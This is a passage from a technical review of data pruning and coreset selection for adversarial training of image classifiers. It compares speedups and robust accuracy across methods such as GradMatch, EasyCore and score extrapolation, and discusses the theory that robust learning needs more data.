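The ⅓ represents the time to compute the last-layer gradients, which is about as long as a forward pass, or roughly a third of a forward-backward pair. With ten steps in both places, c is 0.94, close to the 0.95 implied by Li and colleagues' timings. The formula excludes the solver's running time.

Suppose a 100-epoch run trains on the full data for the first 10 epochs as a warm start, then on 30% of the images for the other 90, and makes four selections. The 90 subset epochs are equivalent to 27 full-data epochs and the selections to 3.8, so the whole run takes the equivalent of 40.8. The speedup is about 2.5, compared with the 3.3 that the subset fraction suggests. The warm start accounts for more of the shortfall than the selections do.

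This fixed overhead matters more as the subset shrinks. Keeping 10% of the images gives a speedup of 4.4 instead of 10. Even a tiny subset could not raise the speedup above 7.2, because the warm start and the selections alone take 13.8% as long as training on all the images.

Dolatabadi and colleagues avoid most of this loss by shortening the run. Each full epoch of their warm start replaces 1/f epochs on the subset. In the worked case, the 10 full epochs would replace 33 subset epochs and leave 67, so the whole run would take the equivalent of 33.8 full epochs, a speedup of 3.0. This run also has fewer weight updates than the 100-epoch version, so the two speedups are for different amounts of training.

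In most of their experiments, the warm start replaces about 60% of the scheduled epochs, so under this rule it also accounts for about 60% of the images the model processes. Much of the robustness of their coreset models may come from this full-data phase.

### How often to select again

In Dolatabadi and colleagues' 60-epoch runs on half of CIFAR-10, selecting the coreset more often gave slightly higher robust accuracy. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD-50 at 8/255 and the time taken, with 60 epochs on all the data as the baseline.

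| New subset every | CRAIG: speedup | CRAIG: robust accuracy (points) | GradMatch: speedup | GradMatch: robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs | 1.98 | 0.0 | 1.96 | +0.1 |
| 5 epochs | 1.96 | +1.4 | 1.94 | +0.3 |
| 1 epoch | 1.77 | +1.2 | 1.76 | +0.9 |

Selecting every five epochs took hardly any extra time. The differences in robust accuracy are about a point and could partly be noise.

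Under the cost model, selecting a subset with a one-step attack, as in these runs, takes 0.12 of a full epoch. The timings roughly agree. Choosing a new subset every epoch instead of every ten epochs added 59 minutes. If the warm start took up the same share of the run as in the ResNet-18 experiments, that meant about 22 more selections, each taking 0.16 of a full epoch. If selection had used a ten-step attack, choosing a new subset every epoch would have reduced the speedup to about 1.1.

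### Combining subsets with one-step training

One-step training takes less compute per epoch, so each selection takes more compute relative to an epoch. With one attack step in both training and selection, c rises to 0.67. Even so, keeping half the data cut Dolatabadi and colleagues' one-step run from 31 to 16 minutes and changed robust accuracy by no more than 0.4 points.

Their ten-step run on all the data took 293 minutes on the same type of GPU, so the combined method was almost 18 times as fast. This speedup is the product of three factors: 2.0 from training for 60 epochs instead of 120, 4.7 from the faster attack, and 1.9, the smallest, from the coreset.

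However, when Dolatabadi and colleagues raised the perturbation budget at test time above the 8/255 used in training, one-step training fell further behind full PGD training than PGD training on coresets did.

### When a scoring run pays for itself

Some methods need a complete training run before they can score anything. Let S be the cost of that run as a share of one full adversarial run. Training n models on the pruned data then costs S + nf, compared with n for training them all on the full data. Pruning saves computation only if

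$$n>\frac{S}{1-f}$$

Nieth and colleagues' best scores come from an adversarial training run on all the data, so scoring takes as much computation as one full run (S = 1). If a user then removes a quarter of the images, training four models on the rest only breaks even, and the fifth brings the first net saving. If the user removes half, the saving starts with the third model. The scoring run also produces a robust model, which on CIFAR-10 was more robust than the one trained on the pruned data, so someone who needs only one model would have no reason to train another.

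Reuse makes more sense for someone who trains many models, for example to tune hyperparameters, but the scores must carry over from one model to another. Ramesh and colleagues describe the average input gradient norm as a property of the dataset that does not depend on the model. EasyCore also needs only an ordinary training run, which took 0.55 times the computation of an adversarial run in the earlier estimate. At that ratio, a 20% subset reduces total computation from the first model onward, and a 60% subset does so from the second.

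Nieth and colleagues' results show that pruning with scores from ordinary training can work poorly for adversarial training. An ordinary run takes so little compute that removing a quarter of the images would give a speedup of about 1.2 on the first model. But AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 per pixel fell by 4.0 points with these scores, compared with 1.6 points with scores from adversarial training. With half the images removed, accuracy was 39.5% with scores from ordinary training and 44.9% with random selection. The ordinary-training scores worked better with a Euclidean budget, where removing a quarter of the images lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points.

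### Score extrapolation

Schmidt and colleagues reduce the cost of scoring by computing scores for a sample of the data and predicting the rest:

1. Draw a random sample, such as 20% of the images.
2. Train a model on the sample and compute the importance scores in the usual way.
3. Use this model to turn every image in the dataset into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images.
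4. Predict the score of each remaining image from the scores of similar images in the sample.
5. Keep the images with the highest scores and train the final model on them.

The simpler version of step 4 averages the scores of the k nearest neighbours, with closer neighbours counting for more:

$$\hat S(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{-d_i}S_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{-d_i}}$$

Here S_i is the score of neighbour i and d_i is its distance from x in the embedding space. If three neighbours at distances 0.5, 1 and 2 have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the predicted score is 0.16, while a plain average would give 0.2. The other version links each image to its neighbours in a graph and trains a small neural network to predict the scores, so a prediction can also use information from images beyond the immediate neighbours. On ImageNet its predictions correlated better with the true scores (0.42 against 0.38), but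 the whole procedure took 829 minutes instead of 687.

If a is the share of the data scored and f the share kept, scoring and one training run together take about a + f times as much work as a full run. Scoring a fifth of the data and keeping half takes 0.7 of a full run, a speedup of 1.4. Scoring all the data first would take 1.5 full runs. The ratio of the two is 0.47, and Schmidt and colleagues measured 0.50 on ImageNet with ordinary training.

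Averaging over neighbours pulls unusual scores towards the middle. Schmidt and colleagues found that the predicted scores were less spread out than the true ones, and that the largest errors were often on images with odd backgrounds, several objects or poor quality. This could be a particular weakness in adversarial training, where atypical images seem to do the most harm.

Nieth and colleagues removed a quarter of 50,000 synthetic images and trained adversarially on the rest, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Robust accuracy was 50.4% with predicted scores, 52.3% with true scores and 48.0% with random selection, compared with 53.3% when training on all the images. The predicted scores recovered a little over half of the advantage that true scores have over random selection. Schmidt and colleagues present these figures as CIFAR-10 results, but Nieth and colleagues report them for the synthetic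 images.

The earlier paper also tested removing half the images, which the later one did not. At that level, selecting images by predicted scores gave 42.1% robust accuracy and 67.1% clean accuracy, compared with 45.4% and 78.2% for random selection.

Neither result demonstrates a saving. Nieth and colleagues predicted scores for those 50,000 images from known scores for about 150,000 others, three times as many images as in the dataset they pruned. The larger test, on two million synthetic images, had a more realistic ratio, and Schmidt and colleagues put the extra computation below 6%. With a Euclidean budget of 128/255, robust accuracy was 81.3% with predicted scores and 80.8% with random selection. But the number of training steps was fixed, so halving the dataset saved no time, and scoring added computation.

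### Why results from different attacks do not mix

Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, and a weaker attack gives a looser limit. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail.

The gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy varies between models, so subtracting a fixed amount from PGD results would not make them comparable to AutoAttack results. Li and colleagues tested every model with both PGD-50 and AutoAttack at the same stage of training. On CIFAR-10, the gap ranged from 2.8 points for full TRADES training to 7.2 points for MART with Adv-GRAD-MATCH and Bullet-Train. That variation is about as large as the losses from pruning, and it can reverse a ranking. Full MART training was ahead of full TRADES training under PGD (52.6% to 51.8%) but behind under AutoAttack (46.9% to 49.1%).

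Pruning also looked less harmful under PGD. In all eight of their comparisons between a pruned run and full training, the loss in robust accuracy was 0.2 to 2.5 points larger under AutoAttack. For Adv-GLISTER with TRADES on CIFAR-10, the loss was 5.8 points under PGD and 7.5 under AutoAttack. FGSM is even less reliable than PGD because it takes only one step.

### The methods side by side

The table groups the results by attack. All are for CIFAR-10 except those for score extrapolation, which are for synthetic images of the same kind. The attack budget is 8/255 per pixel unless the last column gives another. Each change in robust accuracy is relative to the same study's run on all the data with every image attacked. "Est." marks speedups estimated from pass counts, including those of any scoring run.

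| Method | Share kept or attacked | Whole-run speedup | Robust accuracy (points) | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the epochs, no selection (Li and colleagues) | 100% kept | 2.0 | +1.5 | AutoAttack |
| Adv-GLISTER (Li and colleagues) | 30% kept | 2.9 | −5.1 | AutoAttack |
| Adv-GRAD-MATCH (Li and colleagues) | 30% kept | 2.8 | −3.9 | AutoAttack |
| Bullet-Train (Li and colleagues) | Steps vary by image | 2.2 | −1.1 | AutoAttack |
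| Random pruning, one-step training (Kaufmann and colleagues) | 40% kept | 1.9 | −11.1 | AutoAttack |
| Loss-based pruning, one-step training (Kaufmann and colleagues) | 40% kept | 1.8 | −19.3 | AutoAttack |
| RCS, contrastive training (Xu, Zhang and colleagues) | 20% kept | 3.3 | −2.0 | AutoAttack |
| Entropy ranking (Losch and colleagues) | 50% attacked | 1.5 (est.) | −2.7 | AutoAttack, Euclidean length 0.5 |
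| Dynamic uncertainty (Nieth and colleagues) | 75% kept | 0.6 (est.) | −1.6 | AutoAttack |
| Score extrapolation (Schmidt and colleagues) | 75% kept | Below 1 (est.) | −2.9 | AutoAttack |
| Removing hard images late in training (Lee and colleagues) | 80% kept | 1.04 (est.) | +1.6 | Adaptive Auto Attack |
| CRAIG or GradMatch, TRADES (Dolatabadi and colleagues) | 50% kept | 1.9 | −2.7 | PGD-50 |
| GradMatch, one-step training (Dolatabadi and colleagues) | 50% kept | 1.9 | +0.3 | PGD |
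| RCS, TRADES (Xu, Zhang and colleagues) | 20% kept | 2.1 | −2.6 | PGD-20 |
| EasyCore (Ramesh and colleagues) | 20% kept | 1.3 (est.) | No full-data run | PGD-20 |
| Margin selection (Ye and colleagues) | 25% attacked | 1.3 | +2.2 | PGD-40 |
| AGAT (Asante and colleagues) | 20% attacked | 1.2 | +2.4 | PGD-50 |
| Selection by loss (Mendonça and colleagues) | 50% of each batch kept | 1.02 | About 0 | PGD |
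| Random-change test (Gupta and Narayan) | 30–40% attacked | 2.0 | −0.6 | No standard test, 4/255 |

Only three rows show training at least twice as fast with a loss of no more than two points under AutoAttack. They are halving the epochs, which involves no selection; Bullet-Train, which drops no images; and RCS for contrastive training, where the full run lasts 1,000 epochs. The two selective methods that gained more than two points were tested under PGD and compared with full-attack baselines that were low for their type of network.

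The two pruning rows from Li and colleagues need a further correction. Their speedups are for 200-epoch runs, because only those timings appear to include data selection. But training on all the data for 100 epochs took less time and produced a more robust model than training on it for 200. Compared with that 100-epoch run, Adv-GLISTER's 200-epoch model is only about 1.5 times as fast to train and is 6.6 points less robust. Adv-GRAD-MATCH's is about 1.4 times as fast to train and 5.4 points less robust.

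### The scale of the evidence

The largest dataset used to test pruning for adversarial training is the set of two million synthetic images, each 32 by 32 pixels. Xu, Zhang and colleagues used ImageNet-1K for contrastive training, but also at 32 by 32 pixels. Gupta and Narayan attacked selected images from ImageNet. The largest dataset used to test gradient matching is ImageNet-100. The networks include ResNet-50 and wide networks of 28 and 34 layers, so the largest have a few tens of millions of weights.

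One of the two ImageNet-100 results for gradient matching may not involve coresets. Dolatabadi and colleagues list 50 epochs for the PGD run, a warm start of 25 epochs and a subset fraction of 50%. Under their warm-start rule, 25 epochs on the full data replace all 50 epochs on half the data, so none remain for training on the coreset. The measured times are consistent with this, since the CRAIG and GradMatch runs took 49% and 47% as long as the full run. If the listed settings are correct, the run shows that halving the epochs did little harm, but it does not test gradient matching.

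Both the savings and the losses could change on larger datasets. Nieth and colleagues argue that coreset selection does not scale efficiently because the selection itself takes too much computation. They also cite earlier findings that adversarial training on large synthetic datasets does not lead to robust overfitting. Without that overfitting, pruned runs would lose the advantage they have on CIFAR-10, where they are compared with a baseline that has trained for too long.

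For language models, the examples to select are prompts. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) proposes training on the natural distribution of language restricted to harmful responses, with prompts and responses keeping their relative frequencies. It argues that a limited budget is better used on prompts that are likely to draw out harmful text than on prompts that almost never do. If one prompt leads to a harmful response a hundred times as often as another, it also appears a hundred times as often in training. This criterion ranks examples by probability, whereas the image methods rank them by gradient, loss or difficulty. It allocates a fixed budget, so it has no speedup to compare with those in the table.

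## Does pruning conflict with the need of robust models for more data?

Pruning removes training examples, but adding examples is one of the most dependable ways to make a model more robust. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a theoretical reason for this by proving that, in a simple model of the data, robust classification needs many more examples than ordinary classification. If the same is true of images, a subset large enough for ordinary training may be too small for adversarial training.

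### The Gaussian model

The model has two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is a vector of d numbers equal to yθ* plus noise, where θ* is a fixed vector with Euclidean length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The noise is independent in each entry, with standard deviation σ at most a small constant times d^(1/4). In high dimensions, the noise in a single entry can therefore be much larger than the signal, and the class becomes clear only when many entries are summed.

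One labelled example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. The classifier takes w = yx as its weights and predicts the sign of w · x′ for a new input x′. The signal terms in this product add up to about d. The noise terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so they total about σ²√d, which is a small fraction of d if the constant is small.

An attacker who can shift every entry by ε prevents this cancellation by pushing each entry against the sign of its weight, so even weights that are almost pure noise add to the attack's effect. The score changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or roughly 0.8εσd when the weights come from one example. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. To keep the attack's effect below the signal, n must be on the order of ε²σ², or ε²√d at the highest noise level.

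Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved that this is close to the best possible. At that noise level, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d}\ \le\ \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}\ \le\ c'$$

where c and c′ are constants. Below the lower limit, no learning algorithm can have an expected robust accuracy of more than about 50%, however much computation it uses. A classifier that always predicts the same class does as well.

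The proof of the lower limit uses the best estimate of θ* from n examples, whose entries are small when n is small. If they are all below ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Given the training data, both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart.

For example, let d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, with every entry of θ* equal to 1 and σ = 4.8. A classifier built from one example has about 99% ordinary accuracy, but only about 50% when an attacker can shift each entry by 0.25. Averaging five examples raises robust accuracy to about 99%. With 100 times as many dimensions, and σ raised so that one example still gives 99% ordinary accuracy, reaching the same robust accuracy takes about 18 examples. The growth in the number of examples needed approaches the square root of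 d only in still higher dimensions.

### What the theorem implies for a fixed image dataset

The theorem describes how the need for data grows with dimension but gives no minimum size for a real dataset. In the 3,072-dimensional case, the exact lower bound is too weak to rule out robust learning from a single training example. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues also point out that real images may contain less noise than the model assumes, and that a network's architecture can supply some of the missing information.

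The need for more data also depends on the kind of data. In their second model, every entry is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robust accuracy, but a classifier that first rounds each entry to +1 or −1 needs only one, because rounding undoes any attack that changes each entry by less than 1. MNIST images are nearly black and white. Adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robustness but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. This may be why Kaufmann and colleagues could remove 60% of MNIST without measurable harm, while the same cut was harmful on CIFAR-10.

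The theorem's lower limit applies to the number of examples the algorithm has seen, including any it later discards. A fixed random subset is just a smaller dataset, so the limit applies to its size. An algorithm that examines all n examples before choosing k of them has still seen n examples, so the theorem does not rule out good performance with a small k. In the Gaussian model, selection would probably help little, because the examples are almost unrelated apart from the weak signal they share. Selection could help more on image datasets, because they contain near-duplicates and mislabelled pictures.

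Experiments on real images do show a gap between ordinary and robust accuracy. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (over 600,000 images with its extra training set). On SVHN, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, a wide network classified nearly all the training images correctly under attack, but on test images its robust accuracy was 47% and its ordinary accuracy 87%. They suggested that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly.

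### Gains from unlabelled and generated images

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that in the Gaussian model the additional examples do not need labels. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled ones.
3. Run adversarial training on both sets together.

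"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" (Carmon et al., 2019) added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and trained a WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES. The model reached 62.5% robust accuracy against the paper's strongest PGD attack at 8/255, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES model, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. The same images raised the clean accuracy of a network trained without adversarial training by only 0.4 points.

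On SVHN, adding 531,000 images without their labels to a core set of 73,000 raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 75.3% to 86.0%. Using the true labels gave 86.4%, so nearly all of the benefit came from the images themselves.

Later work replaced collected images with generated ones. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 7.5 points over earlier methods that used no generated images. They measure a classifier's robustness by the average distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. They prove that this robustness differs between generated and real images by at most the average distance the generated images of each class would have to move to become the real ones.

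These gains weaken the suggestion that CIFAR-10 is too small. A generator trained only on the original training images adds no new observations, so at least part of the earlier shortfall must have come from the training method. Adversarial training seems to need many different images, even if they all derive from a small dataset.

### How robust accuracy scales with data

The largest study of this effect is by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained eight networks, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. For perfectly realistic images, they modelled the loss as

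$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training examples, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The other constants come from fitting the formula to the results. With good generated images, the most efficient use of extra computation is to increase N and D at about the same rate, so 100 times the computation calls for roughly ten times the data.

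Their best network trained on 500 million samples, 100 times as many as in 100 epochs of CIFAR-10. It reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 70.69% and 71.07% for the two previous best results. A smaller network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% with about as much training computation as the 70.69% model, which had 267 million. Some of the improvement therefore came from using computation for more data instead of a larger network.

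The fitted curves level off near 90%, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. Part of the limit comes from the test itself. The researchers showed people the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network and judged that 727 of them no longer clearly showed the labelled object.

These scaling laws do not separate the benefit of new images from that of longer training. Training used almost every image only once, so doubling the number of images also doubled the length of training. The laws therefore do not show how much robustness a model loses when it trains for equally long on fewer distinct images, which is the relevant question for pruning.

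Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) compares 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary models. The best AutoAttack accuracy is 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 44.78% on CIFAR-100, both at 8/255, and 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024. All three records belong to MeanSparse, a technique that modifies a network after training, so additional data may have contributed nothing to the latest CIFAR-10 gain, from 73.71% to 75.28%.

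### Does robust accuracy fall faster when data are removed?

Ramesh and colleagues, who introduced EasyCore, also trained ResNet-18 networks on random subsets, using either ordinary training or TRADES. The table compares clean accuracy after ordinary training with accuracy against PGD-20 at 8/255 after TRADES.

| Dataset and measure | 60% of the data | 20% of the data | Points lost | Relative loss of accuracy | Relative rise in error |
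|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.30 | 84.56 | 8.74 | 9% | 130% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 46.27 | 36.27 | 10.00 | 22% | 19% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 73.76 | 55.06 | 18.70 | 25% | 71% |
| CIFAR-100, robust | 22.40 | 14.05 | 8.35 | 37% | 11% |

Robust accuracy lost a larger share of its starting value than clean accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, partly because it started lower. In percentage points, it fell slightly more than clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and much less on CIFAR-100. Robust error rose by a smaller share than clean error on both datasets. The SVHN results of Carmon and colleagues also depend on the scale. The unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 10.7 points and clean accuracy by only 2.4, but they reduced robust error by 43% and clean error by 45%.

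It is better to compare whether accuracy has begun to level off. The next table gives the average accuracy gain, in points, per doubling of the data, calculated from the same random subsets.

| Increase in data | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 12.9 | 6.2 | 15.5 | 3.5 |
| 20% to 40% | 6.9 | 6.2 | 14.0 | 5.1 |
| 40% to 60% | 3.2 | 6.5 | 8.1 | 5.6 |

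Each doubling of the training data raised ordinary accuracy by less than the one before, but it kept raising robust accuracy by about six points on CIFAR-10 and by increasing amounts on CIFAR-100. This pattern agrees with the SVHN results of Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues and does not depend on where each accuracy starts. With 60% of CIFAR-10, ordinary training has most of the data it can use, but adversarial training does not.

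The comparison still has several weaknesses. The TRADES runs lasted 100 epochs regardless of subset size, so a model trained on 20% of the data received a third as many updates as one trained on 60%. Some of the drop in performance may therefore come from fewer updates rather than less data. The subsets also stayed fixed throughout training, which makes overfitting more likely than if they had been redrawn. Finally, the evaluation used PGD-20, which is a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

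Training on smaller subsets reduced the TRADES models' robust accuracy mainly by making them worse at classifying clean images. On CIFAR-10, their clean accuracy fell from 78.1% to 66.9%. Of the images they classified correctly without an attack, the share they still classified correctly under attack fell only from 59% to 54%. The fall in clean accuracy accounts for roughly two-thirds of the relative loss in robust accuracy on both datasets.

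### Harmful examples and redundant ones

Pruning could still be compatible with a need for more data if some examples are harmful. Lee and colleagues found that removing hard images late in training raised accuracy under both ordinary and adversarial training, and raised it more under adversarial training. But robust accuracy stopped improving after they removed about a fifth of the data, so the result supports light pruning, not removing half the data or more.

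Heavier pruning might be possible in a large pool, where many examples add little. Carmon and colleagues kept about half of the gain when they used 100,000 unlabelled images instead of 500,000. Their results imply a gain of about two points of robust accuracy for each doubling of the total between 50,000 and 550,000 images. Ramesh and colleagues used at most 30,000 images, and each doubling added about six points on CIFAR-10. The networks and attacks differ, and Carmon and colleagues warn that imperfect tuning makes their trend uncertain, but halving a large pool probably lowers robust accuracy much less than halving CIFAR-10.

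The 500,000 images were themselves selected from a collection of 80 million small images from the web. Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes plus an eleventh class for everything else, and ran it on the collection. For each CIFAR-10 class, they kept the 50,000 images with the highest scores, in total less than 1% of the collection.

Their theory shows why such filtering matters. If only a share α of the unlabelled data is relevant, the number of relevant examples needed grows by a factor of 1/α. When half of the data is irrelevant, a learner needs twice as many relevant examples, and therefore four times as many examples in total. In practice, adding images still raised robustness noticeably when only half of them were relevant.

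### Filtering and guiding generated images

Sehwag and colleagues filter generated images with a second network that classifies images as real or generated while an attacker alters both kinds. They keep the generated images that this network is least able to distinguish from real ones, which gave better results than choosing at random. Nieth and colleagues instead selected from two million generated images by estimated uncertainty, and did almost no better than random selection. Realism may therefore be a better criterion than uncertainty for filtering generated images, but the two methods have not been compared on the same pool.

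Bartoldson and colleagues varied the quality of whole datasets by changing the generator or the number of steps it took to produce an image. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones. When computation grew 100-fold, the most efficient dataset size grew about sevenfold with an FID of 1.8, but only 3.5-fold with an FID of 35.5. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also notes that low-quality generated data limits the benefit of scaling. However, Sehwag and colleagues found that FID did not reliably predict which generator would help robustness most, so it may work better for comparing similar generators than different kinds.

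Discarding generated images wastes the computation that produced them. Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023) say in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* that generating an earlier set of 100 million images took more than 99 GPU-days. Keeping only half of such a set would double the computation per image used. Instead of discarding images, they guide the generator, a diffusion model, so that images of different classes are easier to tell apart.

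They justify this with the Gaussian model. If the real class averages are +μ and −μ, the best averages for generated data are plus and minus

$$\tilde\mu=c\,(\mu-\varepsilon\mathbf 1)$$

where **1** is a vector of ones, and a larger c is better. If μ = (1, 0.3) and ε = 0.25, the generated classes should differ along (0.75, 0.05). The second feature almost disappears because an attacker can nearly cancel it. Raising c moves the classes further apart, which makes the generated examples easier. The theory therefore favours clear, easy images in a generated dataset, at least for a linear classifier.

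### Easy examples when data are scarce, hard ones when plentiful

Sorscher and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, proposed that pruning for ordinary training should keep the easy examples if the dataset is small and the hard ones if it is large. They derived this rule for a linear classifier trained on examples labelled by another linear classifier, where hard examples are those close to the boundary. With little data, the learner's estimate of the boundary is poor, and examples far from the boundary are the most reliable guide. With a lot of data, those examples are redundant, while the ones near the boundary can still refine the estimate.

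If adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training, a dataset that is large for ordinary training could be small for adversarial training. Easy subsets should then remain the better choice up to a larger size in adversarial training. The experiments of Ramesh and colleagues allow a rough test. The table shows the lead of EasyCore, which keeps easy images, over random subsets. The lead is measured in points of clean accuracy so that the two kinds of training can be compared directly.

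| Dataset | Training | 5% kept | 20% kept | 40% kept | 60% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | −0.8 | −7.2 | −6.4 | −3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | −1.4 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | −1.4 | −1.9 | −3.3 | −1.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | +2.4 | +4.4 | +3.4 | +2.7 |
| ImageNet-1K | Ordinary | +2.6 | −3.2 | −2.5 | – |
| ImageNet-100 | TRADES | +2.1 | +1.6 | +0.9 | – |

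In ordinary training, easy subsets did worse than random ones everywhere except with 5% of ImageNet-1K, but with TRADES they did better everywhere except with 5% of CIFAR-10. ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-100 have about the same number of images per class. On these datasets, easy subsets lost their lead between 5% and 20% of the data in ordinary training but still had it at 40% with TRADES. They lost their lead in robust accuracy on ImageNet-100 sooner, between 20% and 40%. The rule predicts this pattern if adversarial training needs more data.

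Results at different perturbation budgets are consistent with this. In the Gaussian model, the number of examples needed grows with ε², so reducing the budget from 8/255 to 2/255 cuts that number by a factor of 16 and makes the same dataset larger relative to what is needed. Lee and colleagues found that removing hard CIFAR-10 images helped at 8/255 but not at 2/255. Their theory can also explain this, because a weaker attack leaves more of a hard image's features usable.

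The two explanations lead to different predictions for very large datasets. Under Sorscher and colleagues' rule, hard examples should eventually become better to keep than easy ones. If hard images contain no robust features, as Lee and colleagues assume, they should never help robustness at 8/255, however large the dataset. The closest available test is Nieth and colleagues' pool of two million generated images, where selecting the images with the highest estimated uncertainty worked about as well as selecting at random. This result doesn't clearly fit either prediction, and uncertainty is an imperfect measure of hardness because it is also low for images that a model always gets wrong.
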